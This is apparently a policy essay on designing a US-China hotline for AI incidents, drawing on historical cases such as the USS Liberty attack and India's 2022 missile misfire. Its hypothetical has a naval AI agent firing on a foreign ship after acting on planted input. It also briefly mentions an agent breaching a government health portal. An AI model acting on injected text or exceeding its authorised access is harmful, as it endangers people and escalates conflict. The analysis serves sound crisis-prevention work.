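Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have arrived if it had gone through the Russian risk reduction centre. They are probably right, because that centre belongs to the defence ministry, but the notice would still have had to get from there to the early warning crews. The American centre is part of the State Department, so a warning from Moscow reaches diplomats first, and whether it gets any further depends on the watch officer's phone calls.

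In the scenario, State B's foreign ministry might have State A's first message by 02:40 while the captain of its nearest warship hears nothing until 03:30. Two-hourly tests between the centres wouldn't reveal this delay. A useful drill would start the clock when State A sends a practice notice and stop it when that captain confirms he has read it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov similarly suggest measuring how quickly the existing centres translate routine messages and distribute them among agencies.

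### The line goes quiet in a quarrel

When China cancelled the maritime safety talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, it also broke off other military contact with the United States. Sources differ on whether it suspended the hotline. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* states that Beijing did. Karson and Koh write that China never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link but cancelled several related military dialogues and left the link dormant, which made it unusable in practice. Their account is more detailed, and it describes a harder problem, because a state that wrongly believes a line is open may lose an hour finding out before it looks for another.

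The risk reduction centres linking Russia and the United States, by contrast, kept working in the same year, even though Russia's relations with Washington were far worse than China's after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Gottemoeller and Zhukov count 891 Russian notices under New START in the first year or so of the war, against 1,182 American ones, in line with earlier years. The traffic collapsed after Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) reports that officials expected the yearly total to fall below a tenth of the 2019 figure. The test messages still continued every two hours.

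One reason is probably that Moscow and Washington still had ballistic missile launches to report to each other. Another may be that governments cancel meetings between generals to send a political signal, while stopping a technician's test message would send none because nobody notices it. If that is right, a channel for AI incidents is safer when run by duty officers who exchange routine messages every day than by a minister whose calls make the news.

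### Damage, and the CATALINK proposal

Physical damage caused the Pentagon link to fail in 2001, and specialists had long worried about more severe damage. Miller cites a Harvard group that warned in 1983 that the Moscow hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". He also cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who reached much the same conclusion in 1991. The two governments have since changed the technology, and the American risk reduction centre now has two backup sites and both satellite and undersea cable links.

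A hotline could be at risk much earlier in a conflict over an AI agent than in a nuclear war. An adversary that planted input to set two states against each other would not want them to talk afterwards. If it could reach State A's maritime-notice feed, it might also try to jam or break the hotline to State B.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, has proposed CATALINK, a global communications system that several states would share and that would survive such damage. The institute says the system is meant to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. Three of its staff, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that outside experts such as the CATALINK team could brief the five main nuclear powers on how to improve their links.

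A shared system would also help a state like State A, whose agent may hit a country with which it has never set up a hotline. But CATALINK addresses equipment failure, which none of the Chinese cases involved. In 2001, Beijing left a call unanswered because it didn't want to take it, and a more reliable line wouldn't have changed that.

### China's objection and the reply to it

Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote a paper in which China set out its official position for a nuclear treaty meeting in August 2023. In it, China puts preventing crises ahead of controlling them and urges all parties to "reject the hypocritical approach of inciting confrontation and creating crises" while calling for lower nuclear risks. On this view, the danger comes from American ships and aircraft near China's coast, and a hotline makes their presence safer without removing it. In a statement reported in Anadolu's *Chinese,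 US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026), the Chinese military agreed that communication helps frontline troops avoid miscalculation but objected to "close-in reconnaissance and harassment".

Chinese commentators don't necessarily think the links are useless. In the South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* (2020), military commentator Song Zhongping blamed the American "pressure and containment strategy" for the growing risk of miscalculation, but added that miscalculation could lead to war without proper channels.

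Gottemoeller and Zhukov reply that the risk reduction centres are themselves a form of crisis prevention, because most of their notices go out before anything has gone wrong. China already has an agreement with Russia on notifying missile launches, and under a 1996 agreement it exchanges data each year on forces near the border with Russia and three Central Asian states. It evidently accepts notifications from a neighbour with which it has agreed rules, but objects to them from a rival whose patrols it wants to stop.

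The objection has some merit for human crews, because the risk of an accident may keep American captains further away. It is much weaker for planted input, because fear of escalation doesn't make an AI agent more careful about what it reads, and a third country that manipulates the agent may be hoping for escalation. China would also need the link if the manipulated agent were Chinese.

### The military working group of November 2026

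American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 as the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. This was the group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), although some news reports, including UA.News's, called it the first. Defense-Aerospace (2020) records the first meeting, held by video in October 2020. Four meetings in six years is a slow pace for a group concerned with emergencies.

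Cynthia Carras, responsible for China policy at the Pentagon, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei represented China. They agreed that practical measures to reduce risk were important and discussed additional channels. Neither government published specific commitments. China's defence ministry spokesman said on 13 November, ten days after the meeting ended, that the talks had dealt with avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation.

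The group's main business is a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry announced on 26 September that the two sides would sign one, the same day the separate AI incident channel was announced. UDN's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成*, a Taiwanese report, notes that the White House left the memorandum off its own list of results. The Chinese announcement did not make clear whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing ones or define which events call for consultation.

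Beijing does not seem to be causing the delay this time. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, cites unnamed sources who say that China proposed the memorandum and is keen on it, but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. This is one newspaper's account, but it suggests that China is not always the reluctant party.

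Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* reported in mid-November that neither side had announced a signing. The US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Their navies held maritime safety talks in Shanghai that week and agreed on topics for 2027.

Washington and Beijing have made similar promises before. They agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, and in the autumn of 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels. Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China* noted at the time that such channels had existed for years but had sometimes fallen out of use. According to UDN's report, a better test of the new memorandum than its signing date is whether commanders on both sides have the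 authority to use it when an incident happens.

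## Past attacks that a state explained as accidents

Even when a link works and an officer is allowed to use it, the other side may not believe the message. Israel in June 1967, India in March 2022 and Russia in October 2022 each told another government that its forces had attacked, or launched a missile, because of a mistake or a fault. The explanations came after about two hours, two days and eleven days, respectively. No AI agent was involved, but each state had to explain an act it said it had not intended, as State A would.

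### USS Liberty, June 1967

On the fourth day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli jets and torpedo boats attacked USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, in international waters off the Sinai coast. They killed 34 of its crew. The declassified telegrams in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* give the sequence almost to the minute. In Israeli time, six hours ahead of Washington, it ran:

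- **14:05.** Jets begin about six strafing runs.
- **14:28.** A torpedo hits the ship.
- **15:39.** The commander of the US Sixth Fleet, who does not yet know whose forces attacked, authorises his pilots to destroy them if necessary.
- **16:14.** The US naval attaché in Tel Aviv cables that Israel has admitted the attack, calls it an error and sends "abject apologies".
- **16:40.** The fleet recalls its aircraft.
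- **17:17.** President Johnson's message about the aircraft goes out on the hotline to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin.

It is unclear from the telegrams when Israeli commanders realised that the ship was American. Liberty's crew saw two Israeli helicopters circling at about 14:55, apparently to offer help, which the crew declined. Two days later Walt Rostow, one of Johnson's advisers, studied intercepted Israeli radio traffic and thought that the base that first learned the ship's nationality might not have told other units. Israel probably spent some of the two hours before the notice finding out what had happened.

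The notice came before American aircraft could reach the ship. Martin, in *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet*, had told his pilots that they could use "force including destruction" to protect the ship, and he expected the first of them to arrive at about 17:15. At 16:16, two minutes after the attaché's cable left Tel Aviv, the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington also authorised whatever force the ship's defence required. Without the notice, American pilots might have mistaken Israeli boats or rescue helicopters near the damaged ship for attackers.

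An Israeli military spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Bloch, had given the report to the attaché, Commander Ernest Castle, at the Israeli military's foreign liaison office. Castle sent his cable to both the fleet and Washington. According to Gettys's *Memorandum for the Record* (1967), the Pentagon's command centre received it at 16:45, five minutes after the fleet had ordered the recall. If Castle had written only to Washington, the pilots would have flown on longer.

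Diplomats would probably have been slower than the attaché. The American embassy was in Tel Aviv and the Israeli foreign ministry was in Jerusalem. In ADST's *Israel's Attack on the USS Liberty* (2013), the diplomat Arnold Schifferdecker put the trip between them at 45 minutes to an hour. When Secretary of State Dean Rusk summoned the Israeli ambassador in Washington that day, the ambassador had heard nothing about the attack from his own government and had learned of it from an American official.

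Rusk protested strongly but also thanked Israel for owning up so quickly. He said the speed "may have avoided very serious consequences in many respects".

### Washington's message to Moscow

The attack also forced the United States to send a notification of its own. The Soviet Union supported Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was accusing American aircraft of fighting for Israel. If the Soviets saw aircraft leave an American carrier and head for the Egyptian coast, they might believe the accusation.

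At 16:15 Foy Kohler of the State Department told the diplomat in charge of the Soviet embassy that eight aircraft were going to investigate an attack on an American ship and had no other purpose. Kohler did not yet know who had attacked it, but he called again at 17:00 to say it was Israel. Johnson repeated the assurance in a hotline message 17 minutes later and asked Kosygin to inform the "proper parties". About an hour later, Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Nasser.

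Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, was advising Johnson in Washington during the crisis. He said in 1968 that this had been a very successful use of the hotline and had made a big impression on the Russians. He was judging his own side's work, but the quick reply and the message to Nasser support his assessment.

The message was inaccurate. When Kohler said that the aircraft were only going to investigate, their pilots had permission to destroy the attackers. By the time Johnson repeated this on the hotline, the fleet had recalled the aircraft. Neither error did any harm, because the aircraft turned back before they met anyone. If they had sunk an Egyptian boat an hour after Kohler's call, Moscow would have had good reason to think that Washington had lied. A state needs to check with the commander of its forces before promising what they will do.

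### Israel's reasons and the American reaction

Israel gave no reason for the error in its first notice. At 15:00 the next day, Bloch telephoned Castle and read out seven points. These included claims that Liberty had been in a combat area that Egypt had closed to neutral ships, had flown no flag, had moved at "high speed" towards the enemy coast and resembled an Egyptian supply ship, El Quseir. Castle asked whether this was Israel's official explanation. Bloch could not tell him, and rang back two minutes later with the heading "Further information on yesterday's incident with the American ship".

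Some of Israel's explanation was easy to contradict. *The Israeli Attack on the USS Liberty*, an American report from July 1967, put the ship's speed at five knots, about jogging pace. The United States insisted in its formal note to Israel that Liberty had been flying its flag in clear weather. In comments printed in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Defense Attaché Office in Israel to the White House*, Castle pointed out that El Quseir was less than half Liberty's size and had none of its elaborate antennas.

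Castle, who had received both Israeli messages, still thought that the attack was a mistake, though he did not believe the reasons Israel gave for it. He blamed a "trigger happy" navy that wanted a share of the victory the army and air force were winning.

Others also doubted that the attack was a mistake. Clark Clifford, an adviser to President Johnson, told a White House meeting on 9 June that an accident was inconceivable, and the note-taker recorded that the president fully agreed. According to the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, American officials told the Israeli ambassador the next day that they could find "no satisfactory explanation". Their formal note called the attack "quite literally incomprehensible" and, at the least, reckless. It demanded compensation, discipline for those responsible and orders to prevent a repetition. The note also gave the wrong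 times for the attack, although the Americans were the ones attacked and had two days to check.

Much of the argument since then has been about whether Israel knew what it was attacking. Israeli aircraft had flown over the ship before the attack, and its markings were plain. The evidence for a mistake includes the rescue helicopters, the quick admission and the confusion that Rostow found in the intercepted messages. The admission is weaker evidence than it seems, because Israel could not have denied the attack for long. Liberty had survived, and its crew had photographed the attackers and noted a boat's number. Greenberg, an Israeli officer, wrote the state's official version for the military's history department. Oren (2000), in *The 'USS Liberty'*, used declassified records to argue that the attack was not deliberate, and declared the case closed. A mistake seems more likely than a deliberate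 attack, but Oren's verdict came 33 years later and has not ended the dispute.

The Israeli prime minister's offer to compensate the families reached Washington the day after the attack, before any agreement on the cause. In May 1968 Israel paid the full American claim of $3,323,500 for the families of the dead, according to JTA's *Israel Pays Full $3,323,500 Compensation for Liberty Attack Victims*. A year later it paid another $3,566,457, mostly to the injured, as JTA reported in *Israel Pays Further Compensation for Attack on Liberty* (1969). The claim for the ship took 13 years to settle. JTA's *Final Settlement Reached with Israel on U.S. Claims Resulting from Israel's Action* describes an agreement in which Israel promised $6 million in three yearly instalments. This brought the total to almost $12.9 million.

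These payments are weak evidence that the attack was an accident, since a state that had ordered it might pay as much to keep a powerful friend. But they show that two governments can agree on compensation while they still disagree about what happened. State A could offer to pay for the survey ship's repairs without waiting to learn who wrote the text in the feed.

### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan, March 2022

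At 6:43 pm on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air defence centre detected a fast object over India. Pakistan said the object suddenly turned towards Pakistani territory, and that it had tracked the object from Sirsa, in northern India, until it came down near Mian Channu, in Pakistani Punjab. The object was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

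Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on 10 March, and its government protested to India the same day. India's defence ministry gave a public explanation on 11 March in a short statement, reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). The ministry said that during routine maintenance "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile". It called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced a high-level inquiry. The crew must have known almost at once that a missile had launched, but the ministry did not say when its leaders found out or why they took two days to tell Pakistan.

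India offered no evidence in its statement and did not name the missile. Pakistan already knew the flight path and had the wreckage, so it learned little from the statement except India's claim that the launch was unintentional. Kimball notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that Pakistan did not fire back. By the time India made the statement, Pakistan had seen two days pass without another missile.

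Pakistan summoned India's chargé d'affaires and told him that "simplistic explanations" would not be enough, according to Pakistan's Foreign Ministry in *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile*. It asked what safeguards India had against accidental launches and demanded a joint inquiry because the missile had landed in Pakistan. India had an obvious reason to refuse, since a joint inquiry into why the missile launched would also show Pakistani investigators how India controls it. State A would have the same problem if State B asked to examine its agent.

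A year after the BrahMos missile firing, Pakistan's Foreign Ministry complained in *Pakistan reiterates its concern on India's irresponsible firing of BrahMos supersonic missile* (2023) that India had neither included Pakistan in the inquiry nor shared the findings. India could have shared the findings even without including Pakistan in the inquiry.

India announced the inquiry's result in August 2022. ProPakistani's *Pakistan Rejects India's One Sided Inquiry on Accidental BrahMos Missile Incident* (2022) quotes the Indian Air Force as saying that three officers caused the accidental firing by departing from standard procedures. India dismissed all three. It still called the launch an accident, but now blamed human error instead of a technical malfunction. Pakistan rejected the outcome as insufficient and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry.

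India may have blamed a "technical malfunction" before it knew the real cause, or because that explanation was less embarrassing. Either way, it would have been better to say on 11 March that it did not yet know the cause. The government later treated the incident more seriously, telling a High Court that the launch might have brought the two countries close to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

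### Why the India-Pakistan agreements did not help

India and Pakistan already had agreements on warning each other, but none clearly covered this launch. Their 2005 agreement requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests. BrahMos is a cruise missile, which flies under power through the atmosphere, and a state cannot give advance notice of an accidental launch.

A 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan requires immediate notice of any accident with a nuclear weapon that could spread radiation or start a nuclear war. In DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, an unnamed Pakistani official described the missile as nuclear-capable. It was unarmed, so India could reasonably say that the accident did not involve a nuclear weapon, but for several minutes Pakistan could not have known the missile was unarmed. The duty to notify depends on the missile's actual payload,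 which its owner knows, so it can exclude a launch that is dangerous because the other side fears a nuclear warhead.

Under a 1991 airspace agreement, each side is supposed to investigate accidental violations promptly and tell the other what it found. This would have helped Pakistan, but the agreement covers only aircraft. Its drafters wrote it for the machines they knew, as did the drafters of the rules at issue when the American drone was over the Black Sea.

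India did not need a treaty to notify Pakistan of the launch, because the two armies have a hotline between their directors of military operations. There is no public evidence that India used it to report the launch before issuing its statement. The officers who could have called may not have known yet, or may not have had permission to admit anything. India may also have hoped that Pakistan would keep quiet about an incident in which nobody had died. After Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March, an Indian admission could no longer look voluntary.

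### The Russian missile over the Black Sea, September 2022

On 29 September 2022, two Russian Su-27 fighters followed an unarmed British RC-135 surveillance aircraft for about 90 minutes in international airspace over the Black Sea. This type of aircraft carries a crew of up to 30. One of the fighters released a missile some distance from the British aircraft.

After a Russian aircraft released a missile near a British spy plane in 2022, Britain suspended its patrols, and its defence secretary, Ben Wallace, demanded an explanation from his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu. Overt Defense's *British Government Says Russian Aircraft Fired Missile Near British Spy Plane* (2022) reports that Russia investigated and replied on 10 October that a technical malfunction had released the missile. The pilot knew what had happened that day, but Russia took 11 days to explain it and did so only after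 Wallace asked.

Wallace told Parliament on 20 October that Britain did not consider the incident a deliberate escalation, adding that "our analysis would concur it was a malfunction", The Jerusalem Post reported. The War Zone's *Russian Su-27 Released Missile During Intercept Of British RC-135 Spy Plane* pointed out that Wallace's word "released" could mean that the missile had fired properly or that it had simply fallen off. By then Britain had resumed the patrols with armed Typhoon fighters as escorts. The Aviationist's *Russian Su-27 ‘Released Missile’ Near RAF Rivet Joint Aircraft Over Black Sea* (2022) shows the track of one such flight on 18 October.

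Almost a year later, three senior Western defence sources gave a different account in the BBC's *Rogue Russian pilot tried to shoot down RAF aircraft in 2022* (2023). They said the pilot believed he had permission to fire and launched two missiles, and that the first missed its target and did not malfunction. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check the recordings they described, but their account is detailed and they could have known what happened.

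The British aircraft itself intercepted the Russian communications on which this account rests. If the sources are right, Britain probably had the recordings when Wallace accepted the Russian explanation. His analysts could have misread them, but it seems more likely that the government preferred a convenient explanation to a confrontation with Russia during the war in Ukraine. It may also have wanted to hide its ability to intercept such communications. Wallace's polite answer is therefore weak evidence of what the government believed, and weaker than its use of armed escorts.

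Moscow may not have known that its explanation was false. A pilot who nearly shot down a British crew because he misunderstood his orders has a strong motive to blame the missile, and so does his commander. A defence ministry that forwards their report without checking it can mislead another government in good faith. State A's foreign ministry would run the same risk if it relied on the navy's word that nobody had ordered the shot.

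### Comparing the three explanations

| Incident | Delay | Channel | Evidence offered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Liberty, 1967 | About two hours after the first shots | Military spokesman to US naval attaché | None at first, then seven points by telephone | US fleet recalls its aircraft; Washington thanks Israel for its speed, rejects its reasons and claims damages |
| Indian missile, 2022 | About two days | Public statement by the defence ministry | None, but a promise of an internal inquiry | Pakistan does not retaliate; it demands a joint inquiry and does not get one |
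| Russian missile, 2022 | Eleven days | Reply to the British defence secretary's complaint | The result of Russia's own investigation | Britain accepts the explanation in public and sends armed escorts |

All three governments' explanations of what had gone wrong had problems. Israel described a fast-moving ship, but Liberty was barely moving. India blamed the equipment, then blamed three officers five months later. Russia also blamed the equipment, and its account may have been false from the start. The claim that the government had not ordered the act was more credible. Castle believed it in 1967, though he dismissed everything else Israel told him, and the BBC's sources said the pilot had misunderstood what he had permission to do, rather than received an order from Moscow to shoot down the aircraft.

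The receiving states also relied far more on their own evidence than on anything the other side sent. Liberty's crew had photographs, Pakistan had radar tracks and wreckage, and Britain apparently had the pilot's own words. State B would have less evidence of this kind, because although its radar can follow a patrol boat, an agent that acts on planted input need not discuss its target over the radio.

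The three cases can't show that a quick explanation prevents retaliation. None of the victims retaliated, whether the explanation took two hours or eleven days, and they had other reasons for restraint. Israel was a friend of the United States, the Indian missile hurt nobody, and the Russian one missed. In 1967, a quick notice did change what armed forces did, because the aircraft were already on their way. No public account of the other two cases describes a counterattack that an earlier message could have stopped.

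Three well-known incidents that ended peacefully are also a biased sample. If a victim had struck back before the explanation arrived, historians would probably classify the episode as a war, and if both governments had kept quiet, the public would not have heard of it. These cases therefore can't show how often an honest explanation fails.

None of these states blamed an outside manipulator. Israel accepted full responsibility, India dismissed its own officers, and Russia blamed its own missile. Each explanation made the state giving it look careless or incompetent, which gave the other side some reason to believe it. State A would be blaming somebody else, possibly State B itself. Pakistan spent a year disputing India's account of an accident that India had admitted was its own fault, so State A should expect much more skepticism.

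## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

State A would find the incident easier to handle if the two governments had already agreed what counts as an AI incident, who sends the warning and who reads it. In September 2026 the United States and China promised to set up a channel for such warnings. They have published very little about how it would work, so most of the design is still open.

### How the US-China channel came about

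In 2023, the United States and China met in Woodside, California, for their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. A large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to pursue the idea, but the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned to export controls, which limit what American technology China can buy. That November, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

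The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In May an American official said the White House wanted a channel but had not decided how formal to make it.

Karson and Koh report that after Trump visited Beijing that month, China's foreign ministry announced an AI dialogue between the two governments. They held the first session in September during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, and UDN reports that the two teams agreed at the session to set up the incident channel. The American proposal for warnings about acts that could be mistaken for an attack became public on 20 September.

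The two governments announced the result separately. In a fact sheet issued on 25 September, the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said on 26 September that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and start a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

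The White House described the outcome in similar terms but wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", and added that the leaders had agreed to use that wording. The Chinese statement used "AI". The difference could cause trouble during an incident, because a duty officer might reasonably doubt that the software on a patrol boat counts as super intelligence. The two sides need to agree on definitions before they set up a hotline.

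Kelly and colleagues point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so the channel rests on two parallel announcements. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.

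UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November. No public account has confirmed that it took place or what it settled. This is only weak evidence of failure, since China's commerce ministry announced the September session after it had ended, at a regular press conference. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. That meeting would be a natural occasion to publish details.

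### What the announcements leave open

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, told the news agency AFP that "the real questions" were whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has explained publicly what happens after an alert. The published wording also leaves these points open:

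- whether military AI agents count
- whether a state should report suspected manipulation or only malfunctions
- how soon a warning has to go out
- whether the other side has to answer

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations will allow (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). If he is right, the channel's design should be modest enough for both governments to sign, even if that leaves it incomplete.

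### Malfunctions, manipulation and weapons

Four published proposals fill some of the gaps. In their 2021 CNAS paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement, for military systems that operate mainly at sea and in the air. In 2024, Shugart proposed extending the existing American and Chinese rules of conduct to uncrewed craft.

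Both 2026 proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and share an author. Karson and Koh describe a narrow channel for urgent notifications. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, describe a standing dialogue that would write shared definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

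A channel for malfunctions alone would be the easiest to agree on, because nobody has to accuse anyone. But when State A's operators stop the agent at 02:16, they don't know whether it malfunctioned, so State A would have to stay silent or guess. India's changing account of its 2022 missile launch shows how much harm a wrong first explanation can do.

Karson and Koh avoid this by defining an incident broadly to include malfunction, compromise, misuse and unexpected behaviour. Planted input is a form of compromise, so it is covered. They leave out slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, because these don't call for an emergency message.

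It is harder to decide whether to include weapons. Governments are secretive about them, so a channel limited to civilian systems would probably be ready sooner, but it would be useless to State A, whose navy owns the boat. Horowitz and Scharre's agreement and Shugart's extended rules would suit the boat much better, but they aren't designed for an agent that breaks into a hospital's network.

Godek and Elmgren include both, with separate military and civilian subgroups. They would adapt existing defence channels, including the Defense Telephone Link, for military AI in the physical world. That link would need thorough changes, because a call currently requires two days' notice. Their division also leaves a gap between the subgroups. If a military AI agent broke into a power company's computers, an officer would have to work out which subgroup to notify. A single address that accepts every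 notice and sorts it afterwards would spare the officer that decision.

The presidents' understanding about human control of military AI could discourage reports about weapons, because a report might be read as admitting a breach. The size of this effect depends on what the presidents agreed, which Bessent describes in two ways in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. One shot from a patrol boat might breach the first version but is unlikely to breach the second. The two governments should agree in writing on the second, narrower version, or agree that a notification is not an admission of a breach.

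### When nobody knows who caused it

Karson and Koh would keep "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" out of their channel. They also don't want anyone to use it to argue about who was responsible for an incident or to exchange intelligence. They argue that a channel limited to shared risks and technical facts gives neither side an advantage and would be more likely to survive a quarrel.

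This works well for State A on the first night. State A can report that the boat was its own, that it has stopped the agent and that its operators have found suspicious text in a feed. It doesn't have to name a culprit, which it couldn't do at 03:00.

To State B, the incident may look both adversarial and attributable to a state, because a foreign patrol boat has fired on its ship. If State B's duty officer applied the exclusion based on what he sees, he could refuse a message that might change his mind. The test therefore has to depend on what the sender reports, even if the receiver suspects something else.

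Finding the author creates another difficulty. Suppose that on the third day State A traces the text to a server used by State B's intelligence service. The incident would now be state-attributed, so the engineers comparing records would have to stop when each side most needs to check the other's evidence. State B would also infer from their silence that an accusation was coming.

The exclusion makes even less sense if the evidence points to a third state. States A and B are then both victims and have good reason to share information. Under a strict reading, though, they would have to do so elsewhere, because a state was behind the attack.

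An adversary that wanted State A and State B to stop talking could exploit the channel's rules by planting clues that pointed to State B's government.

The remedy is to keep accusations out of the channel while still allowing states to report incidents. A state could report any incident whose cause it can't yet explain, as in the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The two sides would then use the channel to exchange only technical facts about the incident until both agreed to close it. Any accusation would go through diplomats, much as the American navy keeps its exchanges with Russian attachés separate from protests. Karson and Koh call their recommendations provisional, and their word "clearly" can be read to allow this approach, but a duty officer needs more explicit wording.

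### Named events or an officer's judgement

Bessent's term "serious incidents" also needs a definition that an officer can apply quickly. VOA collected several suggestions. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Australia reported a similar case in 2026, saying that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

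The suggested triggers give different answers when applied to the boat and to a break-in like the Australian one:

| Suggested trigger | State A's boat fires one shot | An agent breaks into a foreign health data portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to internet resources (Triolo) | No | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Yes, if the damage is serious | Only if the break-in does serious harm |
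| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| An act that the other side could mistake for an attack (American proposal) | Yes | Probably |

Karson and Koh's threshold seems too high for this purpose. A single hole in a survey ship doesn't require a large-scale response, although retaliation for it might. The American test is better because it is based on the danger of misreading. But it relies on an embarrassed officer to judge how his rival will see the incident, and he may persuade himself that nobody will mind.

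A list of named events leaves him less room for that. It also lets his superiors authorise the notices in advance, as they do at the nuclear risk reduction centres. But lists go out of date, and those in the India-Pakistan agreements did not cover the 2022 launch.

A list of effects should stay useful longer than a list of machines. It might include an AI agent firing a weapon, crossing a border, entering a network in the other country without permission, or failing to obey an order to stop. An officer can recognise each one without knowing its cause. The American test could then cover events that nobody anticipated.

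The type of incident could also determine how senior a message's recipients are. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. A website break-in should probably stay with the duty officers, because a president who hears about every one will soon stop paying attention.

### Civilian or military hosts

Karson and Koh would house the channel in civilian agencies because they think military links are especially easy to disrupt for political reasons. China's cancellation of the maritime safety talks in 2022 supports this view, though they concede that any channel between the two countries could be disrupted this way.

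Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release. The State Department already runs the American risk reduction centre, and CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, which has technical staff and is close to the political leadership. The regulator is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, so they specify that it should take part as a state body.

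A civilian host is further from the boat, so State A's warning would have to pass from its navy to its civilian host, then to State B's civilian host, and then to State B's navy. Norway's notice about its research rocket stalled on a path like this in 1995.

The American risk reduction centre deals with this by having a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh copy this arrangement for an AI centre but give the deputy's post to CAISI, which leaves out the military officer, the person best placed to contact the fleet. An AI centre could easily have two deputies, one from CAISI and one from the military.

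Officials prepared the AI dialogue's November session under the trade consultation mechanism, with the US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier in charge. Neither of the 2026 proposals suggested this arrangement. It gives the AI talks senior attention and ties them to trade talks that both governments badly want to continue, but it also exposes them to tariff disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal will test relations. Trade negotiators can reasonably set up the channel, but an office that doesn't negotiate tariffs should then take over its daily work.

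### Two parties or many

Karson and Koh want only the United States and China to take part at first, because those two lead in advanced AI and each extra member would make coordination harder and bring its own agenda. Horowitz and Scharre envision an international agreement, and the Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK would connect several states.

The case for more members is that agents' mistakes can affect more than two countries, as Australia found out. But a large membership carries a particular risk when someone has planted input. If State A sent its warning to twenty governments, one of them might have planted it. That government would learn that the trick had worked, how long State A took to notice and what its operators had found.

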